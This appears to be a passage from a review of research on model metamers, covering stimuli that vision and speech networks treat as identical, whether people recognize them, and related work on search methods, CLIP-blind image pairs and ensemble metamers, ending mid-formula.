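Strong smoothing did the most damage at the first layer, presumably because early layers respond to fine detail that a smooth image lacks. It did much less damage at the final layer, where it produced images with recognizable parts. For example, the last layers turned a photograph of a flamingo into an image with several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly weakened the smoothing, the activations still matched very well, but the images barely resembled anything natural. These images were in effect unrecognizable model metamers, although Mahendran and Vedaldi did not test them on people.

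Feather and colleagues left the priors out because they wanted to test whether a network, without help, ignores only the differences that people ignore. A prior is unsuitable for this test. If a network responds in the same way to a photograph of a bear and a patch of static, a prior steers the search towards the bear, and the result may look natural partly because of the researcher's knowledge of photographs. Priors are reasonable when the aim is to show what information a network has kept.

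They did test the effect of priors by adding both penalties to the search on a standard AlexNet. With the strongest of three smoothing coefficients, only 2 of 400 metamers for the first ReLU stage passed the tests. Following Mahendran and Vedaldi, they then used weak smoothing for the two earliest stages, ten times as much for the next two and a hundred times as much for the rest. The images were also greyer than expected, so they tried a second version with a starting step cap of 16 instead of 1.

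These choices gave the priors a good chance of producing recognizable metamers. The researchers chose the coefficient for the pixel-range penalty by judging which value made a few examples most recognizable. Yet the metamers that passed tended to match the target activations less well than those made without priors. People recognized the metamers made with priors more often than ordinary metamers, but much less often than photographs.

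### Sounds and three-dimensional scenes

The search works on any stage built from differentiable operations, meaning ones for which a gradient can be calculated. For speech, Feather and colleagues adjusted the sound wave itself. A two-second clip at 20,000 samples per second is a list of 40,000 numbers. Their networks first turned the wave into a cochleagram, a picture of the energy at each frequency over time that imitates the output of the inner ear. Training did not change this step, but the gradient could pass back through it to the wave.

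The starting sound was extremely faint noise, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷. The error, the step limits and the comparison with random pairs stayed the same. The researchers made metamers for 400 clips, each with a different word in the middle, and the network had to give each metamer the same word label as its original clip. Leaving out priors made the move to sound easier, since speech has no obvious equivalent of a smoothness penalty.

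Other versions change what the search adjusts or which network guides it. *MRD* (2025), short for "metamers rendered differentiably", adjusts the shapes and materials in a three-dimensional scene and renders the image from them. Each result therefore corresponds to a physical scene, and researchers can vary an object's shape while keeping its material and lighting fixed. Zanca (2025) describes a search that switches between several networks every few steps.

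### Graphs

Each point, or node, in a graph has a list of features. In a citation graph, for example, a node may be a paper whose features record the words it uses. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* keeps the links between nodes fixed and searches for new features that produce nearly the same activations as the originals. The search starts from random numbers with the same mean and spread as the original features, and its error is the square of the error used for images.

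In four of the five datasets, features take discrete values such as 0 and 1, so the search cannot make small changes to them. It instead adjusts a continuous value behind each feature. When it runs the network, it sets the highest values to 1 and the rest to 0, but it computes the gradient as if the continuous values were the input. Like the altered ReLU, this replaces a derivative of zero with a nonzero derivative that the search can use.

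The study made metamers for the first layer of six kinds of graph network. The new features had a cosine similarity of only 0.02 to 0.46 with the originals (1 would mean they were proportional), but the networks gave 82% to 99.9% of nodes the same label as before. These matches are less strict than those for images and speech, because some labels changed and the study did not compare the activations with those of random pairs. The study also measured similarity by cosine instead of human judgment, so it shows that the networks are insensitive to large numerical differences but does not show whether people would consider those differences important.

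The authors explain the size of the classes with the same kind of count used for images, in which a layer with more units can leave fewer directions free. Consistent with this explanation, widening the layer from 16 to 32 and then 64 units made the networks less likely to give very different features the same label. Adversarial training, skip connections and a smoother replacement for ReLU also helped.

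On two of the networks, the authors also searched for metamers by keeping the features and changing the links. The search ended with graphs almost identical to the originals, yet only about 80% of the labels agreed. The authors take this to suggest that metamers with different links do not exist for these networks, but a failed search cannot establish that. In some graphs, such metamers are easy to construct. Suppose nodes a and c have the same features and the same number of links, and so do nodes b and d. In a standard graph convolutional network, one of the two tested, replacing the links a–b and c–d with a–d and c–b (if not already present) leaves every first-layer activation unchanged, because each node still receives the same information from its neighbours.

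## What people recognize in model metamers

Feather and colleagues tested whether people share a network's invariances by presenting its metamers to people and asking what they saw or heard. If a network is invariant only to differences that people also ignore when recognizing things, people should recognize its metamers about as well as the original photographs or recordings.

### How the experiments worked

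The 400 reference photographs came from ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures that developers often use to train models. There were 25 photographs for each of 16 categories, including bears, bicycles, chairs and ovens. On each trial, a participant saw a cross for 300 milliseconds, a photograph or metamer for another 300, and then a patch of noise, which limited how long the image lingered in vision. The participant then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

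Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a single metamer, so nobody could recognize a metamer by remembering its original. About 20 people took part in each experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk. To check attention, the researchers mixed in 16 trials that showed one of the icons itself, and excluded anyone who got more than one of these wrong. That left 270 of the 341 people who reached the main part of the twelve visual experiments.

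The researchers' 2019 paper, *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, used the same task in the laboratory. Participants there recognized 88.8% of ordinary photographs, and the online participants did at least as well. The short exposure and the online setting therefore do not explain the poor recognition of metamers.

For speech, participants listened to a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle. The response box accepted only words from a list of 793 and suggested matches as they typed. Guessing would be right about 0.13% of the time, and people in the laboratory had identified 86.3% of the words in natural recordings. The online speech experiments used 400 clips and 120 participants in all, again about 20 per experiment.

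A partial impression helps participants more in the visual task than in the auditory one. With only 16 icons to choose from, a participant may do better than chance on a badly distorted picture by noticing, say, a long horizontal shape and ruling out the clock. Feather and colleagues point out that this inflates scores on the visual task, so a score near chance is even stronger evidence that participants did not recognize the picture.

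### Recognition at successive stages

Feather and colleagues first tested five standard vision networks on 22 people. At the early stages, people recognized the metamers about as well as the photographs, because these metamers looked much like the photographs. Human recognition then fell from stage to stage and was close to chance by the last stages. The networks recognized their own metamers at every stage, as the label test guaranteed.

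Participants' errors on late-stage metamers were also consistent with guessing. When the researchers split the participants into two halves and compared which categories each half had confused, they found no reliable agreement. If a metamer of a bear had kept some trace of an animal, participants should have tended to click on the dog or the elephant.

Two speech networks gave the same result. Both first computed a cochleagram, which one network passed through nine trained stages and the other through a version of ResNet50. People's recognition dropped sharply at the late stages of both networks, where the metamers sounded like noise. The 2019 paper had already reported this pattern for other image and speech networks, with people able to recognize metamers from early layers but not from the deepest ones.

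### Labels, textures and the amount of data

Training with labels may be one reason networks develop unnatural invariances, since animals and children learn to recognize things without anyone naming millions of examples for them. Self-supervised training uses no labels. It adjusts the network so that several altered versions of one photograph, such as different crops, produce similar activations. Some methods also push the activations for different photographs apart.

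Feather and colleagues made metamers for four self-supervised networks and compared them with metamers from networks of the same architecture trained on labels. Some of the self-supervised networks had more recognizable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition was still poor overall and approached chance at the final stages. Self-supervised training is meant to make a network invariant to alterations its designers choose, such as cropping, but these networks evidently became invariant to much more.

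Another possible cause was texture bias, the tendency of networks to rely on surface texture where people rely on shape. A network with this bias might classify a patch of fur-like pattern as a bear. Training on Stylized ImageNet, a set of pictures with altered textures, makes networks depend more on shape. People found the metamers of two networks trained this way just as hard to recognize as those of the ordinary versions, though texture bias may still contribute to the problem.

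Metamers from five other networks, trained on larger datasets, showed the same decline when 21 people tried to recognize them. Large datasets do make networks better at recognizing unusual pictures such as line drawings and silhouettes. But across 26 vision networks, accuracy on such pictures had no significant correlation with how well people recognized final-stage metamers (−0.16 and −0.17 on two benchmarks). Adversarial training and an architectural change that reduced aliasing both made metamers more recognizable, but people still recognized late-stage metamers less well than photographs.

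### Why the test asks for recognition

Colour scientists test a metamer by checking whether people can tell it from the original. Feather and colleagues considered this test too strict for a network trained on a single task. A person comparing two pictures can use any difference between them, such as which way a bear is facing. A network that only names objects can discard that information, and the parts of the human brain that recognize objects may discard it too. Even a perfect model of human object recognition could therefore have metamers that people easily tell from the original.

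The relation between the two tests is easier to see with sets. For a reference stimulus x, let Cₗ(x) be the network's discrimination class at stage l, as before. Let D(x) be the stimuli that people cannot tell from x, and R(x) the stimuli that people put in the same category as x. The two tests ask whether every model metamer falls inside one of the human sets:

Indistinguishability: Cₗ(x) ⊆ D(x)

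Recognition: Cₗ(x) ⊆ R(x)

Anything that looks identical to a picture of a bear also looks like a bear, so D(x) lies inside R(x). If people can't recognize a metamer, they can therefore also tell it from the original, so a network that fails the recognition test would fail the stricter test too. Finding recognizable metamers, however many, can't prove that the network's whole class lies inside R(x), because the search finds only a few of its members.

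Passing is weak evidence by itself that a network shares people's invariances. A network that copies its input unchanged from stage to stage cannot recognize anything, but it passes perfectly because the only stimulus that produces the same activations as x is x itself, which people will recognize. The early stages of most real networks pass for nearly the same reason, since they discard so little that their metamers resemble the originals. A metamer that looks different from its original and is still recognizable is much better evidence that people and the network share an invariance. Feather and colleagues suggest adding a same/different test to separate these cases.

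Failing shows only that the activations at a stage are not sufficient to explain how people recognize the stimulus. The brain may still compute something like them. There is good evidence that human hearing uses averages of sound features over time, yet when Feather and colleagues matched speech on averages of this kind, people could not recognize the words. A word depends on the order of its sounds, which an average over time discards. People presumably use such averages for other purposes and recognize words with the help of something else.

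The comparison also assumes that the human system merges different stimuli into one response on the way to recognizing them, which may not be true. Suppose one activation in the brain represents the spoken word and another represents the speaker's voice. The same word from two speakers might give (2, 5) and (2, 9). A listener can identify the word from the first number alone, so recognition is invariant to the voice even though the activations differ. Feather and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy they found might arise because brains keep information about voice or pose in separate directions, while networks trained on a single task discard it. They did not test this idea, but they suggest that training on several tasks might encourage the same separation in networks.

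### Networks that predict brain activity well

Neuroscientists often judge a network by how well its activations predict recordings from the brain. The five networks in Feather and colleagues' first experiment ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th at the time on Brain-Score, a public benchmark of this kind. People could recognize hardly any of the late-stage metamers made from these networks.

The researchers tested 26 vision networks against recordings from four areas of the macaque visual system. For each area, they picked the stage of each network that best predicted the recordings, then checked whether networks that predicted the recordings better also had more recognizable metamers at that stage. The correlations were modest for V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the two later areas, and none of the four was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

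Measurement error limits how high such a correlation could be. If two quantities are perfectly related but each measurement contains some noise, the measurements will not correlate perfectly. The researchers estimated this limit, known as the noise ceiling, from the reliability of each measure, meaning how well it agrees with a repetition of itself. For IT, the reliabilities were 0.97 for metamer recognition and 0.87 for the brain score, which gives

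√(0.97 × 0.87) = 0.92

The observed correlation was well below this, so noise does not explain why it was weak.

The hearing analysis used 17 networks and brain scans of eight people listening to 165 natural sounds. Across the whole auditory cortex, the correlation between how well a network predicted brain responses and how well people recognized its metamers was −0.06. In the region most responsive to speech, it was 0.58, with a ceiling of 0.78 and a corrected p-value of 0.08. The result for the speech region does not show that the two are unrelated.

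With only 17 networks, a measured correlation of 0.58 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the two measures may well be related in speech areas.

The general mismatch probably arises because brain scores depend on natural stimuli. Suppose a brain area responds to an animal's outline and a network stage responds to its fur. In photographs, bear outlines and bear fur nearly always occur together, so the network's activations predict the brain's responses well. If a synthesized image contains the fur-like pattern without the outline, the network stage still responds but the brain area does not. Ono and colleagues note more generally that accurate predictions do not reveal which changes to an image would leave those predictions the same.

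### Metamers for peripheral vision

Researchers cannot compute a brain's activations and gradients, so they have to infer human discrimination classes from what people report. One approach is to build a model of human vision, synthesize metamers for it and test whether people can tell them apart.

*Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* (Wallis, Funke and colleagues, 2019) re-examined a well-known 2011 experiment of this type by Freeman and Simoncelli. Their model of peripheral vision averaged texture features over windows that widen with distance from the point of gaze. The model's scale is the width of a window divided by that distance. People could not tell two synthesized images apart up to a scale of about 0.5, which is close to the scaling of neurons in visual area V2. Many researchers took this to mean that the model's metamers were also human metamers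 of natural scenes.

But the participants had only compared synthesized images with each other. Like two samples of white noise, these images may share a discrimination class that does not contain the original.

Wallis and colleagues therefore included the originals. They showed three images one after another, two of them identical, and asked which was the odd one out. Of the 20 photographs, ten contained mostly textures such as grass and gravel, and ten had more structure, such as buildings, faces and long edges. At a scale of 0.5, people easily told the originals from the synthesized images. They could no longer do so once the scale fell to about 0.36 for the texture-like photographs and 0.22 for the others. The 0.22 figure is an extrapolation, because the smallest scale the researchers could synthesize was 0.25, and people still noticed the difference at that scale. A version of the model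 that used features from a trained network also failed to produce human metamers.

Broderick and colleagues measured how much the choice of comparison matters. They showed two images for 200 milliseconds each, with a half-second gap, and changed either the left or the right half of the picture. Participants reported which side had changed. These are the largest scales at which people could not tell the difference when the model matched brightness and contrast energy:

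| Images compared | Largest undetected scale |
|---|---|
| Original and an image synthesized from noise | 0.065 |
| Original and an image synthesized from another photograph | 0.068 |
| Two images synthesized from different photographs | 0.114 |
| Two images synthesized from different noise | 0.252 |

The middle two rows come from a single participant, who was one of the researchers. Still, human vision appears to average over windows nearly four times as wide when the test compares only images synthesized from noise. The results also depended on the photograph. Even with very large windows, people were right less than 60% of the time for a picture of a llama, much of which looked like cloud, but they easily spotted changes to a city skyline.

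Participants in the recognition experiments had to name the category of the original image, which avoids the problem of comparing synthesized images with each other. This task also measures something much coarser than discrimination experiments do, since those test which differences people miss in a brief view with their gaze fixed.

### Searching outward from a photograph

A model of vision can reveal human metamers only if it is already fairly accurate. In *MAME* (multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration), Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this dependence by starting with a photograph and changing it until people noticed. A network supplies the directions in which to change the image, and the participant's answers determine how far to go.

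To find directions, the researchers ran 1,000 photographs through an adversarially trained ResNet50. At an early, a middle and a late layer, they computed how strongly each pair of features occurred together, summed over all positions in the image. They then used a statistical method to extract components that varied independently across the photographs, and kept three per layer. They could increase or decrease each component, which gave 18 directions.

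Eight people took part. On each trial they saw the original and a changed version in random order, then a repeat of one of them, and said which of the two had been repeated. The computer generated new images during the experiment, making the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. This procedure settles near the change that a person detects 70.7% of the time. The images appeared 4, 8 or 12 degrees of visual angle from the point of gaze. Including these three distances, there were 54 conditions, each with 25 trials per person.

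The average thresholds, in standard deviations of a component across natural photographs, were:

| Layer | 4 degrees | 8 degrees | 12 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50.7 | 67.5 | 70.8 |
| Middle | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Late | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the components account for different shares of the variation at each layer. Kamao and colleagues therefore also measured how much the images at threshold differed from the originals, using contrast and three measures of image similarity. By every measure, people tolerated the largest changes in the directions from the early layer.

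The researchers conclude that the early layer aligns least well with human vision. They reason that any step in one of these directions changes the network's features, so the image immediately leaves the network's discrimination class. The further the image can move before a person notices, the further the human class extends beyond the network's.

This is compatible with the recognition experiments, in which early stages did best, because the two methods test for opposite errors. Feather and colleagues changed images in ways that did not affect the network's responses and tested whether people could still recognize them. Kamao and colleagues changed images in ways that did affect the network's responses and tested whether people noticed. An early layer can respond to almost everything people see and also to a lot that they miss, especially fine detail away from the point of gaze.

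The search also depends on the network. It explored three components per layer out of a vast number of possible directions, and Kamao and colleagues found late features harder to manipulate in other networks. They obtained points on the boundary of a human discrimination class, at a chosen rate of detection, but most of that boundary remains unexplored.

### Scenes that people take to be the same

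People may also mistake a different picture for one they have just seen because it fits their understanding of the scene. Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding* using MetamerGen, which generates images from a blurred version of a photograph and detailed information about the places where a viewer looked.

In the main experiment, 45 people viewed photographs while a camera tracked their eyes. Each photograph disappeared after between one and ten fixations, which are the pauses between eye movements. Over the next five seconds, MetamerGen generated a new version of the scene from that viewer's fixations. The viewer then saw either this version or the original photograph for 200 milliseconds and answered "same" or "different". Viewers called 29.4% of the generated scenes the same. A separate group of 12 people saw scenes generated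 from randomly chosen locations instead of their own fixations, and they called 27.7% of these the same. The difference was not significant.

A smaller experiment with ten people tested how much the blurred image and the fixated details each contributed. Viewers accepted 54.5% of the scenes generated from both, 45.8% of those generated from the blurred image alone and 8.4% of those generated from the fixated details alone. The overall layout of a scene evidently mattered more than its details.

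The first of these figures, 54.5%, is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the same generator achieved only 29.4%. Raina and colleagues suggest that the scenes made from fixated details alone were so obviously wrong that viewers became more willing to call the others the same. Signal detection theory is designed to remove this kind of response bias. In the formula for d′, the increase from 29.4% to 54.5% raises z(F) by about 0.65. If the rate of "same" answers to true repeats rose by an equal amount on the z scale, d′ would not change, meaning that viewers could tell the scenes apart as well as before.

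These scene metamers also match less closely than metameric colours do. A viewer compares a brief image with a five-second-old memory, and two scenes that pass this test might look obviously different side by side. The best predictor of which scenes viewers accepted was DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgments that responds to a scene's content as well as its appearance. Similarity between individual pixels did not predict which scenes they accepted. But a model combining eight measures explained only 3.9% of the variation in viewers' answers.

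## Whether the mismatch depends on the search method, the stimuli or the network

A search for a metamer returns one image from a very large class. For ResNet50's last 2,048 features, the class around a photograph has at least 148,480 dimensions. One unrecognizable metamer proves that the class contains such images, but it does not show how much of the class they make up. The search might tend to end in noise, or the mismatch might disappear for ordinary photographs or be peculiar to the network tested.

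### How the loss function shapes the result

Similar experiments have led researchers to conflicting conclusions. The 2019 metamer paper found that people could not recognize images matched to deep layers, but Mahendran and Vedaldi had recovered recognizable parts of a flamingo from such layers with the help of natural-image priors. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, argue that the main reason for such conflicts is the loss function, the quantity that the search minimizes. They write it as

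loss = ‖g(xₜ) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(xₜ)‖ + λR(x)

where g gives the activations at the chosen stage, xₜ is the reference stimulus and x is the current image. The first term is the relative error that Feather and colleagues minimized. R is an extra penalty, and λ determines how much it counts.

Nanda and colleagues compared three choices of R. With R = 0, the search only matches activations. A "human-leaning" penalty favours images that look natural, and an "adversarial" penalty favours images that look as different as possible from the reference. The adversarial penalty is the negative of LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance based on the early layers of an image network and tuned to human judgments of similarity.

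They then used LPIPS to estimate how often the synthesized image was closer to the reference than to the noise from which the search had started. These are the results for two versions of ResNet50:

| Penalty | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51% |
| Human-leaning | 16% | 46% |
| Adversarial | 0% | 14% |

Nanda and colleagues conclude that human-leaning penalties make networks look more human than they are, while the adversarial penalty reveals invariances that humans don't share in nearly every network, including adversarially trained ones. They recommend comparing networks without a penalty, because the adversarial one gives almost every network a score near zero.

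The bottom row is weaker evidence than it appears. The adversarial penalty maximizes LPIPS distance and the images are also scored with LPIPS, so the low scores are partly a result of the design. No people judged these images or the human-leaning ones.

In one test, online workers chose whether each image synthesized without a penalty looked more like the reference photograph or the starting noise. They chose the photograph 5% of the time for the standard ResNet50 and never for two other standard networks, but 93% to 99.5% of the time for the adversarially trained versions. Guessing would give 50%, so the standard networks' images looked more like the noise than the photograph. This can happen because the search can leave unchanged any part of its starting point that doesn't affect the stage's output, as it did in the small two-unit network.

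In another test, workers matched each synthesized image to one of three candidate photographs, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. They were right 33% to 38% of the time for images from standard networks and 92% to 99% of the time for images from adversarially trained ones. When the three photographs were chosen to be similar, workers were still right 88% to 97% of the time for the adversarially trained networks.

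LPIPS ranked the networks in much the same order as people did, but gave the adversarially trained ones far lower scores. The adversarially trained ResNet50 scored about 50% on images that people matched to the photograph almost every time. Choosing between a photograph and noise is easy, since a rough resemblance is enough. This may be why these workers did so well with adversarially trained networks, even though participants in the recognition experiments named such networks' late-stage metamers less reliably than photographs.

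Feather and colleagues tested whether smoothness penalties make metamers easier for people to recognize. The penalties helped their 20 participants recognize a standard AlexNet's metamers, but the participants did better still with metamers generated without any penalty from an adversarially trained AlexNet. This was true for both step sizes used with the penalties. Other changes to the optimization altered how the metamers looked but left recognition poor. The loss function affects how large the mismatch appears, but changing the network's training reduced it more than changing the search did.

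### Searching for the most different image

A plain search stops when the activations match, wherever in the class that happens. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, instead look for the limits of what a network tolerates. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, increases an image's distance from a reference at one stage (the stretch) while keeping the response of a single later unit close to its original value (the squeeze). In the main experiments, this unit belongs to the final layer and responds to one category, such as cups. The procedure is:

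1. Take 50 lists of 4,096 numbers and turn each into an image, using a generator trained on natural images.
2. Run the images through the network and record how far each is from the reference at the chosen stage, and how much the unit's response has changed.
3. Rank an image above another if it is better on one of these measures and no worse on the other. Where neither image wins, prefer the one that better preserves the unit's response.
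4. Produce new lists resembling the best 30%, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

The method needs no gradients, so neuroscientists could in principle use it on a living neuron.

Fixing one unit's response constrains an image much less than matching a whole stage. A metamer that matches an earlier stage also matches this unit, so the unit's class contains all of those metamers and many other images. At a regular point, the class has 150,527 of the 150,528 dimensions of image space. The generator can reach only a small part of the class because it makes each image from 4,096 numbers. For a unit that responds to chickadees, Tausani and colleagues collected 500 images for each stretched stage and estimated that these images lay on curved surfaces of 10 to 30 dimensions.

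The search also preserves a unit's response only approximately. When it pushed images away from a strong stimulus in pixel space, the response of units in an adversarially trained ResNet50 fell by 34% on average, though most of the resulting images still excited their units as strongly as the top 0.1% of natural images.

When the search stretched the pixels, it mainly changed the images' brightness and contrast. Stretching a middle stage changed their texture and colour, and stretching a late stage changed more abstract properties, such as the viewpoint or the number of objects.

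Tausani and colleagues then showed the images to 25 people for 50 milliseconds each, followed by a noise mask, and asked them to choose among 12 categories. People recognized images from the adversarially trained ResNet50 more often overall than those from the standard one, but less often as the researchers stretched deeper stages. The standard network showed the opposite trend. Its late-stage images were more recognizable than those from the middle stage or the pixels, which did not differ reliably from each other.

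Six other network designs, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, classified the same kinds of image. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 8%:

| ResNet50 that the images came from | Networks judging them | Pixels stretched | Middle stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 40% | 48% | 78% |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 22% | 26% | 64% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 84% | 72% | 72% |
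| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 94% | 86% | 89% |

The table shows that in the late stage, this kind of adversarial training lost its advantage with standard judges but kept a large one with adversarially trained judges. This supports a more limited conclusion than Tausani and colleagues' claim that such training fails to make high-level invariances more interpretable.

The result also depends on the kind of adversarial training. The ResNet50 in the table was trained with a limit on the total length of the change to each image, measured over all pixels together (an L2 limit). The researchers repeated the test on a version trained with a limit on the change to each pixel instead (an L∞ limit). Its images stayed highly recognizable, or became more so, at deeper stages. The researchers measured recognizability in that comparison using networks trained with the same sort of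 limit, and did not test people.

The trend for standard networks seems to contradict the metamer experiments, where late stages gave the worst results. Tausani and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method explores. The generator is another likely cause, because it keeps images close to natural statistics, much as a human-leaning penalty does. The researchers note that their images lack the fine patterns usually found in images synthesized for standard networks.

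Another problem with their direct comparison with metamers is that the late-stage metamers they made for the standard ResNet50 were poorly matched to the reference photographs. Their activations were on average 357 units away from those of the photographs, and two photographs of the same category were only slightly further apart, at 385. For the adversarially trained network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. The standard network's late-stage metamers would very likely have failed the tests that Feather and colleagues used. Other networks recognized only 12% to 31% of them, but a failed search could explain part of that. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about properly matched metamers, which people also failed to recognize.

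### Natural images that a network encodes alike

All of these images are synthetic, and a network might treat ordinary photographs much as people do. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tested this by looking for photographs that a network encodes alike although people see clear differences. The network was CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with captions and was at the time the vision encoder in most open vision-language models. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The study compared embeddings by cosine similarity:

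cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. These limits correspond to angles of less than 18 degrees in CLIP and more than 53 degrees in DINOv2. They called these CLIP-blind pairs. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) used nearly the same method, with limits of 0.9 and 0.55, to find 200 candidate pairs.

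For 150 of the CLIP-blind pairs, the researchers wrote simple questions about the visible difference, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of the 300 questions correctly. A vision-language model got a pair right only if it answered correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%. Of the models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people.

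Several findings suggest that the encoder was partly responsible. The researchers sorted the differences into nine kinds, including orientation, number and viewpoint. Two models built on CLIP tended to fail on the same kinds as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. Nine points are few for a correlation, but the researchers also mixed DINOv2 features into a model that normally used CLIP, and it answered more of the questions correctly. Too large a share of DINOv2, however, made it worse at following instructions. Larger versions of CLIP helped with only two of the nine kinds, "color and appearance" and "state and condition".

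The embeddings of CLIP-blind pairs are similar but not identical, so the pairs are not metamers in the strict sense. How remarkable a similarity of 0.95 is depends on how similar CLIP's embeddings of unrelated photographs are. The method also relies on DINOv2 to distinguish the images, so it misses any pair that both encoders embed similarly.

These pairs also show a milder mismatch than synthesized metamers do. If two photographs differ in which way a dog is facing, people can tell them apart but still call both dogs. In the recognition experiments' notation, the second photograph lies outside D(x), the images that people cannot tell from the first, but inside R(x), the images that people put in the same category. CLIP therefore fails the stricter test on such a pair without failing the recognition test. This is expected from training on photographs, which often requires a network to separate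 dogs from chairs and less often requires it to separate left from right. Such training never requires the network to separate a bear from a patch of static, because the static never appears in the data.

Nanda and colleagues also used random noise, instead of photographs, as the reference. Workers again chose whether the synthesized image was closer to the reference or to the starting noise. For the adversarially trained ResNet50, they chose the reference 71% of the time for one kind of noise and 94% for another, compared with 99.5% for photographs. For an adversarially trained ResNet18, the figures were 29%, 65% and 93%, in the same order. People find noise harder to match than photographs, so the networks are not the only reason for the lower scores. The human-leaning penalty did not work well on noise because it removes the fine detail that noise consists of.

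The vision-language models scored on CLIP-blind pairs are now three years old, and newer ones do much better on related tests. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which tests other weaknesses of multimodal models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66%, 82% and 84% on three groups of tasks, compared with 35%, 60% and 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also found most of the changes between images in *VDiff-Bench*. Current models therefore probably answer many more of the CLIP-blind questions correctly than GPT-4V did, but these benchmarks use different images and do not measure that directly. A model could also improve by making better use of what its encoder already preserves, even if the encoder still treats the same images as similar.

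### Other networks as judges

Feather and colleagues tested whether networks recognize each other's metamers by giving each network's metamers to all the others that worked with the same kind of input. The 28 other vision networks generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50, and metamers from self-supervised networks were recognized no better. So the invariances that people lack are often missing from other networks too.

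How often other networks recognized a stage's metamers also predicted how often people did. The correlation was strong both across 219 stages of vision networks and across 144 stages of hearing networks. Part of it reflects the general decline in recognition from early to late stages, since metamers from early stages resemble the originals and almost any observer can recognize them. Still, researchers can screen a new network by testing its metamers on other networks before recruiting any people.

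Feather and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to idiosyncratic invariances, which are specific to a particular trained network and not required by the task. Large networks have so many adjustable parameters that many different functions fit the training data equally well, and training arrives at one of them. Two networks that give the same answers for photographs can therefore give almost completely different answers for images unlike any photograph.

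This account also helps to explain why adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable. Other networks recognized metamers from adversarially trained networks much more often than those from standard ones, which suggests that the training reduces a network's peculiar invariances rather than just replacing them with others. Reducing aliasing in AlexNet had a similar effect at the intermediate stages. Adversarial training also helped in hearing networks, although metamers from the standard speech network already transferred better than those from the standard vision network. All the speech networks start from the same cochleagram, which may give them more invariances in common.

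Some networks are better substitutes for human judges than others. In the Stretch-and-Squeeze experiment, Tausani and colleagues compared each judging network's accuracy on the different kinds of image with human accuracy. The correlations were high and significant for every adversarially trained judge, but for only some of the standard judges. A claim that an image is "recognizable" because networks recognize it therefore depends on which networks the researchers used as judges.

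### Matching several networks at once

If idiosyncratic invariances cause the mismatch, matching several networks at once should remove many of them. Suppose one network responds only to the sum of two inputs and another only to their difference. The first puts (3, 1) in the same class as (2, 2) and (0, 4), while the second puts it with (4, 2) and (5, 3). Only (3, 1) belongs to both classes. In general, an image that matches the reference x for networks A and B must lie in the overlap C_A(x) ∩ C_B(x), which excludes any change that either network detects.

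In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to groups of three or four networks. Their search takes ten steps to reduce the error for one network, then ten for the next, and keeps cycling through the group. With four networks, it runs for 40,000 steps in total. They matched stages at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth and tested the images on about 25 networks outside the group.

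The results depended on the type of network. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over an image. With or without adversarial training, they produced late-stage metamers that other networks could often recognize. Vision transformers, which can combine information from distant parts of an image at every layer, mostly did not. A group of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks still tended to misclassify. The judging networks' average accuracy was 48% for early stages, 55% for middle stages and 42% for late stages. Previous experiments had usually given less than 20% for late stages.

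The low early-stage figure is odd, because early metamers from single networks are easy to recognize, and matching more networks should only bring the image closer to the original. Alternating between networks may have kept the search from finding a good match. Lukas and colleagues describe the convolutional metamers as more "human-like", but based this on other networks' outputs, automatic measures of image quality and their own inspection of examples. They did not run a recognition experiment with people.

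Even if people could recognize every ensemble metamer, the individual networks would be no closer to human perception, because each would still have all of its own unrecognizable metamers. Only the overlap between their classes would look more human, and that overlap is still enormous. Four networks with 2,048 features each impose at most 8,192 constraints, which leaves at least 142,336 dimensions at a regular point. That is at most about 4% fewer than a single network's 148,480. If such a small reduction can make metamers much more recognizable, the number of dimensions in a class is a poor guide to how closely the class matches human perception.

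### Fifteen families of networks

Ono and colleagues studied this kind of transfer on a much larger scale, using models that predict brain activity from the features of 80 networks in 15 families. They fitted a separate model for each network, person and visual area, which made 1,280 models across eight people and two areas, V1 and hV4. They then synthesized 9,000 metamers, each matching the responses that all the models in one family predicted for a photograph. These matches held much better within a family than outside it.

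Transfer between two families can also work better in one direction than in the other. The nesting of classes offers a simple way to see why. If every image in family A's class also belongs to family B's larger class, A's metamers will always satisfy B, but many of B's metamers will not satisfy A. Ono and colleagues separated such general tendencies from relationships between particular pairs by writing the transfer score from family F to family G as

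T_FG = μ + r_F + c_G + R_FG

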